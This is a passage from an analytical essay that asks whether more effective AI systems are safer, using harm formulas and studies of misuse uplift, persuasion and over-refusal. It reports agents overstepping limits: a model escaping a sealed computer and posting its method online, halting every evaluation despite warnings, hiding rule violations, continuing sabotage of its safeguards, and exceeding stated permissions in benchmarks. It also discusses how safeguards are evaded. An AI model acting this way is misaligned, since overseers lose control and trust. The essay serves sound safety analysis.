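It gives three reasons why the comparison applies to AI. A more capable model can do more damage when it does act against its user's wishes. It often uses methods that ordinary users find hard to follow, so problems are harder to spot. And because it usually works well, people over-rely on it, as drivers do on automated cars, by letting it work alone and giving it more access.

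Early versions of Mythos Preview provided examples. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It escaped and sent the researcher an unexpected email, but it also published details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. On another occasion, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. It stopped every similar evaluation that anyone at the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

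The model did what it was asked to do in both cases, so both would count as successes in a measure of effectiveness. But the model also did something unwanted each time, and even a perfect success rate would not rule that out. The estimate of k at the start of this section misses such cases because it measures only whether the system pursued the operator's goal.

These incidents were rare. Attempts to hide a rule violation occurred in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents of all kinds in its internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. It changed the model's training in response, and it found no clear case of a cover-up by the final version.

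Anthropic had not foreseen the problem. Before letting staff use the model widely, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first such review, and the model passed. But its automated audits had trouble reproducing long sessions on networked computers, where the serious incidents happened. The clean test results were therefore accurate for the test conditions but a poor guide to how the model would behave in actual use.

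#### Fewer failures per task, more failures in total

A simple calculation shows how a system can become more reliable while its failures become more common. Expected harm per day is

$$H = N \times r \times L$$

Here N is the number of tasks a day, r is the chance that the system does something seriously unwanted in a task, and L is the average loss when it does. Suppose people use a new model a hundred times as much as the old one, and it fails a tenth as often per task.

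| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Serious failures per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious failures per day | 0.1 | 1 |

The old model has a serious failure about every ten days, and the new model has one every day. If each of the new model's failures also does twice as much damage, because it has more skill and access, expected harm is 20 times as high. To keep expected harm from rising, developers would have to cut failures per use by at least the combined growth factor of use and damage per failure.

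A rise in total failures can be acceptable, because the new model also does 100 times as much useful work, and people doing that work would also have made serious mistakes. A customer with a single task is clearly better off with the new model. The total number of failures matters more when a failure could harm people who don't share in the benefits, or do damage that no amount of useful work would make up for.

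Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from Mythos Preview's unwanted actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It reached this rating by separately assessing how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. The model seemed less likely to make such an attempt but was better at getting around restrictions. Anthropic also gave only selected partners access to the model, mainly because of its hacking skills.

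Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the model. For example, Anthropic compared an earlier version of Mythos Preview with competitors' models on Petri, an open-source set of tests, and found it to be among the most robustly aligned. But in outside evaluations, when testers showed Mythos Preview a record in which it had apparently already begun to sabotage its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue.

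In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the next model in the series, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour. By September, Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", a change it had already discussed in an August risk report. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The models involved were highly effective throughout this period, but this had given no warning of the incidents.

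### Could safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

If people trust a well-controlled system with more dangerous work, improving control may do harm as well as good. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take this idea further and present an argument that we should not make AI safer at all. They offer it as a puzzle because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion seems absurd.

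The argument begins with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but if she falls from higher up, she may die. Giving her the chalk would therefore be wrong.

The version about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen sooner or later. (They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
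2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time, so there is no need to worry that it will lead to a worse disaster.

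The first premise does most of the work. Suppose an early failure would do damage D₁, a later one would do damage D₂, and safety measures would leave a probability p that the later failure happens. If an early failure would be the only one, the measures are worth taking when

$$p \times D_2 < D_1$$

If the later failure would be 20 times as bad as an earlier one, the measures have to bring its probability below 5% to be worthwhile. If we assume that failure is certain, no measure that delays it can be worthwhile.

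Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the optimist's reply that good safety measures could make p very small. Every measure depends on people or equipment that can fail. Near-perfect safety requires far more precision than doing damage does. And if the power to protect and the power to harm grow together, even a brief period in which the power to harm is greater could be enough for a disaster. These are good reasons to think that p will never be zero, but weaker reasons to think it will be close to 1, as the argument requires unless the later failure is enormously worse than the early one. Cappelen and colleagues do think that the damage might grow without limit, in which case no fixed level of safety would be enough.

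Another reply is that safety measures could limit the damage of a failure as well as its probability, which would reduce D₂. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing damage is usually harder than causing it, and that nothing can undo a death. They concede that some measures reduce both the probability of a failure and its damage. For example, handles fixed to the rock make the climber less likely to fall, and she can also grab them if she does. With such measures, a higher climb need not mean a worse fall. Limits on what an AI system can reach may work in the same way, since they can stop some unwanted actions and contain others.

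A more serious difficulty is that an early failure may not prevent the later one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. If we do, the first attack will be the much larger one on the town, but we should obviously save the village anyway. Similarly, if AI developers carry on after a small disaster, the choice is between D₂ alone and both D₁ and D₂, so preventing the small disaster is plainly better.

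Cappelen and colleagues reply that we can't be sure the later disaster would happen regardless, and that a small disaster might lead people to take more care. This is true, but taking more care would largely mean adopting safety measures, which their argument advises against. The argument is most convincing if an early failure would make people stop building more powerful systems.

Events in 2026 give some evidence about how developers respond to incidents, though these were far smaller than the disasters Cappelen and colleagues have in mind. After OpenAI's agent reached the outside chatbot in September, the company paused training of its most capable models. By mid-November it had resumed training, with the models cut off from the internet.

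## Does a system that helps its users more also help them do more harm?

Better control offers no protection from an operator who wants to cause harm. A thief who asks for a password-stealing program will get a better one from a system that is skilful and obedient. Johnston wrote in "Change my mind" that if the operator is one of our main concerns, we can probably conclude that highly effective systems are unsafe.

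He argues that a person with a highly effective system can do many things they couldn't do alone, and that some of those things are probably destructive. Suppose a system lets a person do 5,000 new things, drawn at random from a pool in which one in every 1,000 is seriously harmful. The chance that none of the 5,000 is seriously harmful is 0.999 to the power 5,000, or less than 1%.

The abilities a system gains in practice are not a random sample of all possible abilities. For example, a system that learned to translate between any two of 72 languages would gain more than 5,000 abilities, counting each direction separately, and hardly any of them would help someone build a weapon. Johnston's argument therefore also needs the premise that a system that helps people with harmless tasks will help them with harmful ones.

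This premise is hard to test directly. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon and count how many succeed, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. According to a METR post (2026), models' scores on many benchmarks seem to rise together across fields, which supports the premise. But a benchmark score measures what a model does alone, and misuse depends on what a person gains from using the model.

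### The same persuasive skill can serve a charity or a fraudster

The idea that a more helpful system also helps users do more harm is most plausible when the harmless and harmful tasks are nearly the same. Asking a stranger to donate to a real charity, for example, takes much the same skill as asking for money for a fake one.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political position, chatted by text with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

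AI moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Practising against the AI did not significantly improve their results.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

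They also tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Nobody in these experiments ran a scam, but one result suggests that the AI's skill at persuasion would carry over to scams. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. A fraudster who had to rely on false claims might therefore keep most of the AI's advantage.

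Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading is a bigger obstacle for a propagandist, who needs an opinion to last until election day, than for a fraudster, who needs only one payment.

Persuading someone also requires reaching them. The participants were paid to take part in online research, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A fraudster's targets can close the window, and better arguments won't persuade people who never read them.

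### Biology novices gained more at a computer than in a laboratory

Biology gives a better test of the premise, because researchers have measured the help that people get both with questions and with physical work.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer. Some could use language models and the internet, and others only the internet. Those with models were about four times as accurate. On three of the four sets of problems that experts had also attempted, the novices with models did better than the experts, who had only the internet.

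Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave about half of them access to language models as well as the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) with only the internet, so the difference means little.

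Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, but the interval around this estimate includes 1, which would mean no effect.

| | Computer tasks | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 57 | 153 |
| Time available | up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
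| What the researchers counted | accurate answers | completed tasks |
| Result with models, relative to internet only | 4.16 times as high | 1.42 times as high |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so the difference can't be due to one using newer models. Refusals probably don't explain it either, because Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off.

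One likely reason is that laboratory work requires skills that people can't easily learn from text. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes the virologist Michael Imperiale, who points out that getting a virus from genetic material takes more than putting the material into cells. Researchers also have to work out why an experiment failed and what to change. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube, where they could watch somebody do the work, as more helpful than any single language model.

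Bad advice was another reason. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. People began one task by choosing materials, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 people as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several materials, and only some of these were right. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them completed the task. The success rate for the manual part may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

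The trial is less reassuring about newer models because Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of this size with those models.

The trial could also have missed a real effect from the older models. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. People with models also tended to get further through the work, even when they didn't finish. In the METR post, one of the people who ran the trial suggests that novices may need longer to learn how to use a model well, and that others may later build tools that make it more useful.

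#### When does a bottleneck break the link?

Speeding up one part of a project saves little time overall if most of the work is in other parts. If a project takes 20 hours of planning and 180 hours of laboratory work, a system that makes the planning four times as fast saves 15 of the 200 hours.

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. If a system gives honest and malicious biologists equally little help there, its low effectiveness in the laboratory still goes with low danger. But a system's success at writing or programming doesn't show that it helps as much with physical work.

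The bottleneck may not last either. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* suggests that laboratories may become automated, which would let AI models run experiments and learn from the results. A novice's poor manual skills would then matter much less.

### Experts may gain more than novices

Trials with novices are weak evidence of how much a system helps people who already have the necessary skills. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic concluded that the model was still below the company's threshold for helping to develop new chemical and biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

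The strongest piece of evidence about this threshold came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each working with an expert in language models, used Mythos 5 to design a way of protecting rice from an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, but two of the three teams without a specialist did better than every team with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans, which took 16 hours, would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

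Anthropic relied on Johnston's missing premise when it treated this result as evidence about weapons. The inference is reasonable, because designing a defence against a disease draws on some of the same knowledge as designing the disease. But the exercise was small, and every team had the model, so graders estimated the time saved without a comparison to teams working without it. Anthropic also did not test whether the designs would work. In Anthropic's other exercises, the model had trouble producing new ideas, and its early plans were often too optimistic.

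Anthropic's chemistry tests found that people with more expertise got more out of the model. A simple calculation shows why this matters. The expected extra harm from misuse is

$$M = A \times (p_1 - p_0) \times L$$

Here A is the number of people who try to cause a certain kind of harm, p₀ is each person's chance of success without the system, p₁ is their chance with it, and L is the loss from each success. Suppose 10,000 novices try, and the system raises their chance of success from zero to 1 in 10,000. That adds one success. If 20 experts try, and the system raises their chance from 10% to 20%, that adds two. A system can therefore be nearly useless to most malicious people and still be dangerous. (The formula takes A as fixed, although a system that makes success more likely may also encourage more people to try.)

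Harm may also grow more slowly than skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Presumably they thought novices account for only part of the risk and would need more than laboratory skill. Their judgement deserves some caution, since forecasters had also expected 27% of the people with models to complete the core tasks in the original trial.

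### Refusals make effectiveness depend on who is asking

A system can be very helpful to most of its users and still give little help to an attacker. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners. The public version, Fable 5, has added classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and certain other subjects. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers one of these classifiers goes to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8.

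Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger. On cybersecurity tasks, where they do, it performs about as well as Opus 4.8. Someone who measured how much Fable 5 helped novelists or accountants would learn very little about how much it helped hackers. Johnston's argument doesn't apply directly to a system like this, because its developer has separated harmless help from harmful help.

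The harder the separation is to get around, the better it works. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the safeguards on the 2025 models they used. Anthropic says that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

An attacker can also try more than once. If a safeguard stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. A company can lower that chance by watching for repeated attempts and closing the attacker's account. It can't do this with an open-weight model, which people can download, run on their own computers, and retrain to stop refusing.

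A more serious attacker might steal the model. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without its safeguards, though the company doesn't think such states are currently prioritizing this. Refusals therefore protect best against people with few resources. The attackers most able to get around them may also be those with the expertise to gain the most from the model.

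### Defenders can use the system too

The formula for M leaves out people who use the same system to prevent harm. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos 5 were organisations that defend important software, because a model that can find a security flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who fix it.

Whether AI makes software safer depends on how much it helps defenders and how much it helps attackers. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Without AI, defenders repair 20 of them, and attackers find 5% of the remaining 80, which is four. With AI, defenders repair 90, but attackers find half of the remaining ten, which is five. The attackers are slightly better off, although the defenders have repaired 70 more flaws. If the defenders had received the system earlier and repaired 95, the attackers would have found two or three.

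Restricted access can give defenders that head start. The head start helps less where defence takes longer, as in medicine, where people have to test and manufacture a treatment before it can protect anyone.

Opposing sides may use the same system to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals. They also warn that if everyone relies on the same few models, power could shift to the companies that decide which positions those models will argue for. In either case, the people being persuaded would still have trouble telling which claims are true.

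### What could the person have done anyway?

Misuse adds harm only to the extent that the system improves on the person's alternatives, which is why the formula includes p₀. In the laboratory trial, five people completed the core tasks with only the internet. Giving them a language model would have added danger only by making them faster or helping them with harder tasks.

How much an AI system adds to what a user can do depends on what the user could do without it. Going by the persuasion experiments, a rich political campaign that can already hire elite debaters would gain about 4.6 points per conversation by replacing them with AI, while someone with no special skill and no money to hire anyone would gain about 8.2. The campaign may be able to reach far more people with the system, though.

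The choice of baseline can also hide a danger. Suppose five companies release models that would each give an attacker the same help. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its model would make no difference, because the attacker could use one of the other four. Yet together the five models may have made the attack much easier than it was before any of them existed. Johnston's fixed-year measure avoids this by comparing every model with what people could do in, say, 2022.

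### What safeguards cost honest users

A system can refuse harmful requests without becoming less effective for other users, but in practice safeguards sometimes block harmless requests too, which researchers call over-refusal. When this happens, a change made for safety lowers effectiveness, whereas better control can improve both.

Over-refusal is hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives a million questions about biology, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious questions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will stop 95 malicious questions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the questions it flags will be harmless.

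Anthropic partly accepted this drawback with Fable 5. It made the classifiers broad and robust so that it could release the model sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. When the classifiers flag a harmless request, sending it to Opus 4.8 hurts the user less than refusing it would. On a test of practical virology, Mythos 5 scored 56%, Opus 4.8 scored 47%, and human experts averaged 22%. An honest virologist who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 would lose some accuracy but still have a strong assistant. In products that developers build on Fable 5, flagged requests are blocked unless the developer arranges for another model to answer.

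Outside these restricted subjects, over-refusal seems rare. Anthropic found very low rates when it tested harmless requests related to its general usage rules, users' wellbeing and political bias. But scientists may be among the most affected, since their ordinary questions can resemble dangerous ones. The post from METR predicts that these false alarms will matter more as models become more useful for science, and recommends introducing safeguards early so that developers have time to reduce the false alarms.

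A safety measure can also make a model worse at tasks it doesn't refuse, a loss known as a safety tax. This could happen because training a model to refuse changes the same internal numbers that it uses for everything else. A separate classifier doesn't change those numbers, so it shouldn't cause this loss. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 score similarly on unrestricted subjects, which fits this expectation.

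Those scores can't show whether safety training makes a model less capable, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same trained model. A better test would compare a model that had received safety training with an otherwise identical one that hadn't. Anthropic had a model close to the second kind, an earlier version of Mythos 5 that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It expected the two versions of Mythos 5 to have broadly similar abilities in dangerous subjects but did not compare their performance directly.

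Refusals can be mistaken for a safety tax if the scoring doesn't separate them from wrong answers. When Zhang and colleagues tested models without human users on virology design tasks, they scored every refusal as zero, so a model that refused more often would have seemed worse at the tasks.

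## What does effectiveness alone tell us once these effects are added up?

A more effective system fails less often, but it also gives more help to people with bad intentions. It may or may not do fewer things that nobody asked for. The small model below, invented for illustration, puts these effects on one scale. Johnston did not propose it, and its numbers don't describe any real system.

The model keeps the earlier split of effectiveness into capability, now written K, and controllability, now written C. As before, both are shares of attempts, and the model treats them as independent. (The earlier formula used the small letters the other way round, and none of the letters below carry over from earlier formulas.) Effectiveness is again

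$$E = K \times C$$

The system does what the operator wanted in a share E of attempts, achieves something nobody asked for in a share K − E, and achieves nothing in the rest. Harm can come from each outcome:

- m is the average harm from a completed task that the operator wanted. It averages many harmless requests with a few malicious ones.
- u is the average harm from a completed task that nobody asked for.
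- f is the harm when a needed task doesn't get done, whatever the system did instead.

Expected harm per task is then

$$H = mE + u(K - E) + f(1 - E)$$

E is only a success rate, so m, u and f should count only harm that would not have happened without the system. This keeps Johnston's comparison with what a person could do anyway.

### Equally effective systems can differ greatly in harm

Suppose first that nobody suffers if a task goes undone, so f = 0. Let m = 0.01 and u = 0.05. If one unit of harm is £1,000 of damage, the average wanted task does £10 of damage and the average unwanted one does £50.

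| System | K | C | E | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unruly | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.0432 |
| Weak | 0.045 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.00045 |
| Useful | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.0108 |

The unruly system is a slightly milder version of Johnston's single-goal system. It gives an operator the same 4.5% success rate as the weak system but does 96 times as much harm, £43.20 per task compared with 45p. The useful system is 19 times as effective as either, and it does a quarter as much harm as the unruly system but 24 times as much as the weak one.

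The figure of 96 depends on the invented values, but the gap would also be large with other values. Even if unwanted tasks were no worse on average than wanted ones, the unruly system would do 20 times as much harm as the weak one because it completes 20 times as many tasks.

*VirtualCrime* (2026) tests how language models behave when they carry out crimes in a simulation. Models that apparently succeeded about equally often had different rates of what the paper calls "over-harm", at 18.3% and 5.0%. The paper also warns against calling a model safer just because it scores lower on dangerous tasks. Later training or better tools could make the model more capable without changing its tendencies.

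### The range of harm that effectiveness allows

Suppose we know a system's effectiveness but neither K nor C. Since C can't be more than 1, K must be at least as large as E. It also can't be more than 1. Putting these two extremes into the formula, with f still at zero, gives

$$mE \;\le\; H \;\le\; mE + u(1 - E)$$

The lower limit describes a perfectly controlled system, which causes harm only when someone misuses it. The upper limit describes a system that succeeds at everything it tries, so whenever it doesn't do the operator's task, it does something else.

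| Effectiveness | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.045 | 0.00045 | 0.0482 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| 0.855 | 0.00855 | 0.0158 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The range of possible harm is widest when effectiveness is low. As effectiveness rises, the range narrows from both ends. At E = 1, misuse is the only remaining source of harm, so m alone determines how harmful the system is.

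Each range in the table contains all the ranges below it. This happens whenever u is larger than m, so in those cases we can never tell from effectiveness alone which of two systems is safer. The less effective one could be either safer or more dangerous than the other could possibly be.

We can say more if we have some idea how common unruly systems are. Suppose every system with an effectiveness of 0.045 is either weak or unruly, as in the first table. Their average harm equals the useful system's only if about 24% of them are unruly. If 5% are, the average is about 0.0026, roughly a quarter of the useful system's harm. Someone who thinks nearly all useless systems are weak rather than unruly can reasonably expect a useless system to be safer than a useful one. But that conclusion depends on their belief about how many useless systems are weak, and measuring effectiveness more precisely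 would not support it.

Where the possible harm is extreme, the average may be the wrong measure to use. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) proposes treating an AI system as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". In the model, assuming misalignment means setting C to zero, which makes harm equal to uK when f is zero. This rule gives 0.045 for both the unruly and useful systems, and about 0.002 for the weak system. The unruly and weak systems are both ineffective, but the rule separates them because it uses capability, which effectiveness doesn't reveal.

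If the model were true, we could calculate the harm by measuring K as well as E. We would divide E by K to get C, then use the formula to calculate the harm. In practice K is hard to measure, so some researchers test behaviour directly instead.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests models in 5,874 scenarios about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI systems that spread themselves. The model gets a task and two tools for it, one safe and one that the rules explicitly forbid. The safe tool always returns an error, and messages put increasing pressure on the model to finish. Since the forbidden tool takes no special skill to use, choosing it reflects the model's tendencies much more than its ability. It is also the only way to complete the task, so a customer who ranked models by completed tasks would put the model that used the forbidden tool most often first.

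### Whether an improvement lowers harm depends on what has improved

With failure harm back in the formula, we can work out what happens when developers improve control or capability separately.

Better control turns some unwanted results into wanted ones. Each time this happens, it avoids the unwanted result's harm, u, and the harm of leaving the task undone, f, but it adds the average harm of a wanted task, m. Raising C at a fixed K therefore lowers harm when

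$$u + f > m$$

This is true for most ordinary users, but not if the operator wants something worse than what the system would otherwise do, as a thief may.

More capability produces more results of both kinds. With C at 0.95, the system completes 19 wanted tasks for every unwanted one. Each additional wanted task avoids f, adds m, and brings with it one nineteenth of an unwanted task. Raising K at a fixed C lowers harm only when

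$$f > m + \frac{u(1 - C)}{C}$$

With the values used so far, the right-hand side is 0.0126. It depends heavily on control:

| Controllability | Failure harm above which more capability lowers total harm |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.0126 |
| 1 | 0.01 |

More capability would make the unruly system safer only if failing to do a task did almost 20 times as much harm as the average unwanted result. Under perfect control, more capability makes the system safer as long as the harm avoided through fewer failures outweighs the harm from misuse.

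Three invented cases show how much a system's purpose matters. The first is a driverless taxi, which completes a trip only if it arrives without hurting anyone. Its failures are very harmful, and misuse is rare. The second is a general assistant, whose users can usually write an email themselves if they get a bad draft. The third is a thief's assistant, whose failures harm nobody. All three start with K = 0.9 and C = 0.95.

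| | Driverless taxi | General assistant | Thief's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| u | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| f | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Harm at the start | 0.0756 | 0.0109 | 0.430 |
| Harm after raising K to 0.99 | 0.0332 | 0.0119 | 0.473 |
| Harm after raising C to 0.99 | 0.0558 | 0.0095 | 0.446 |

Both improvements make all three systems more effective. They reduce the harm the taxi does and increase the harm the thief does. Improving capability reduces the taxi's harm more, because most of that harm comes from failure. Whether harm rises or falls depends on which improvement the developers made only in the case of the general assistant, so a customer who noticed that the assistant had become more effective couldn't tell whether it had become safer.

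The taxi is also a case in which effectiveness alone can rank two systems. With its values, a taxi with an effectiveness of 0.5 must do between 0.2505 and 0.2755 units of harm per trip, and one with an effectiveness of 0.9 between 0.0509 and 0.0559. The ranges don't overlap, so the more effective taxi is certainly safer. In general, a system with effectiveness E₂ is certain to be safer than one with a lower effectiveness E₁ when

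$$(f - m)(E_2 - E_1) > u(1 - E_2)$$

The left-hand side is the better system's known gain from failing less, after allowing for misuse. The right-hand side is the most harm its unwanted results could do.

The general assistant's total harm rises with K because it completes more tasks of every kind, but its harm per wanted task barely changes. It does 0.0128 units of harm for each wanted task it completes when K is 0.9, and 0.0127 when K is 0.99. People who need a fixed number of emails are therefore no worse off with the more capable assistant.

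### What if capability changes the other numbers?

So far, raising K has left m, u and C alone. This is convenient for the algebra but probably wrong.

The average harm of an unwanted task is likely to rise with capability, if only because a more capable system can carry out larger plans. Instrumental convergence would be another reason, since a more capable system could gather more resources in pursuit of its goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that greater capability makes misalignment more likely as well as more severe. Developers often can't state their objective exactly, so they train a system on an approximation of it. The better the system is at achieving the approximation, the more likely it is to find results that satisfy it without meeting the real objective. The paper gives the example of an apocryphal factory that had a quota for the number of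 nails it produced and made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones.

If this is right, u rises and C falls as K increases. Better training may raise C. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, behaviours related to deception fell by more than half compared with Claude Opus 4.6. Reckless or destructive actions were also unusually rare when the model worked as an agent, but tended to have more dramatic consequences when they happened. Suppose K rises from 0.9 to 0.99 while the share of attempts with the wrong goal falls from 5% to 2.5%. Harm from unwanted tasks then falls unless each task does more than about 1.8 times as much damage as before.

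A fall in control can be hard to see in the effectiveness figure. If K rises from 0.9 to 0.99 while C falls from 0.95 to 0.9, effectiveness rises from 0.855 to 0.891. But the system pursues the wrong goal twice as often, and with f at zero, harm rises by 28%.

There is little reason to assume that control will improve automatically as models become more capable. *FORTIS* (2026) gave models from five families a document stating in plain language what they were permitted to do for a task. The models still exceeded these limits in 45.2% to 66.6% of cases, and more capable models did not consistently do better. *Propensity Inference* (2026) collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models to find out what makes them take actions nobody approved. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to a conflict between goals, but individual models varied a lot, and the study reports this trend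 with less confidence than its results for individual models. This suggests that a single value for C may be too crude, because a model could have a C close to 1 on ordinary tasks and a much lower one when its instructions conflict with its goal.

People also respond to better control by allowing more capability, as in Cappelen and colleagues' climbing argument. Suppose developers improve C from 0.9 to 0.95 and feel safe enough to raise K from 0.5 to 0.99. With f at zero, the harm from unwanted tasks stays almost the same, at about 0.0025, but total harm rises from 0.007 to 0.0119 because the system completes twice as many tasks for malicious users.

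Safeguards can offset that increase by lowering m. Suppose that ten of 1,000 completed tasks are malicious and each of those ten does one unit of harm, so m is 0.01. If a filter blocks nine of the ten and nothing else, m falls to about 0.001, and the number of completed tasks falls by less than 1%. Anthropic found that attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6, with no increase in refusals of harmless requests. But m could also rise with capability, since a more capable system may be able to complete the malicious tasks that do the most damage.

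#### Harm from botched attempts

The model assumes that a system either achieves a goal or does nothing. But a confused system can do damage without achieving any goal, like the coding tool that reportedly wiped a company's database.

We can include the damage from attempts that achieve nothing by adding w(1 − K) to the formula, where w is the average damage per such attempt. More capability then has a further benefit because it makes these attempts rarer. For the useful system, with f at zero, capability lowers total harm if w is more than 0.012. The value of w may be close to zero for a general assistant that can only write text, but larger for one that can delete files.

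Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts at a task made models' errors less erratic. This could lower w if the system compares its attempts before acting. Combining attempts would do little to correct a goal that was wrong in the same way every time, and it can't restore a database that the first attempt deleted.

### From harm per task to total harm

H is the average harm per task, so total harm also depends on how many tasks a system does. If the operators of the unruly system give up after 100 tasks and the useful system does a million, the unruly system does 4.32 units of harm in total and the useful one does 10,800. The useful system does a quarter as much harm per task but 2,500 times as much overall. It also does a great deal of useful work.

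This comparison may make the unruly system look safer than it is, because a system that ignores instructions might not wait for a task before acting. How people use a system also affects the risk from its unwanted actions, not just the number of tasks it does. Anthropic considers serious harm from a model's own unwanted actions very unlikely if the model can't reliably carry out complex technical work and people review everything it does. It expects more risk if the model routinely does the work of a senior engineer with little supervision. So u could differ between these settings even if K and C stayed the same.

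*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication signs mean only that the three interact. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by moving away from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. An extended version of the formula also divides by people's ability to cope afterwards, which the paper notes may be zero if we lose control of a powerful AI system. An average such as u is then very hard to use, because if one unwanted result in a million is a permanent catastrophe, nearly all of u may come from an event that no test has recorded.

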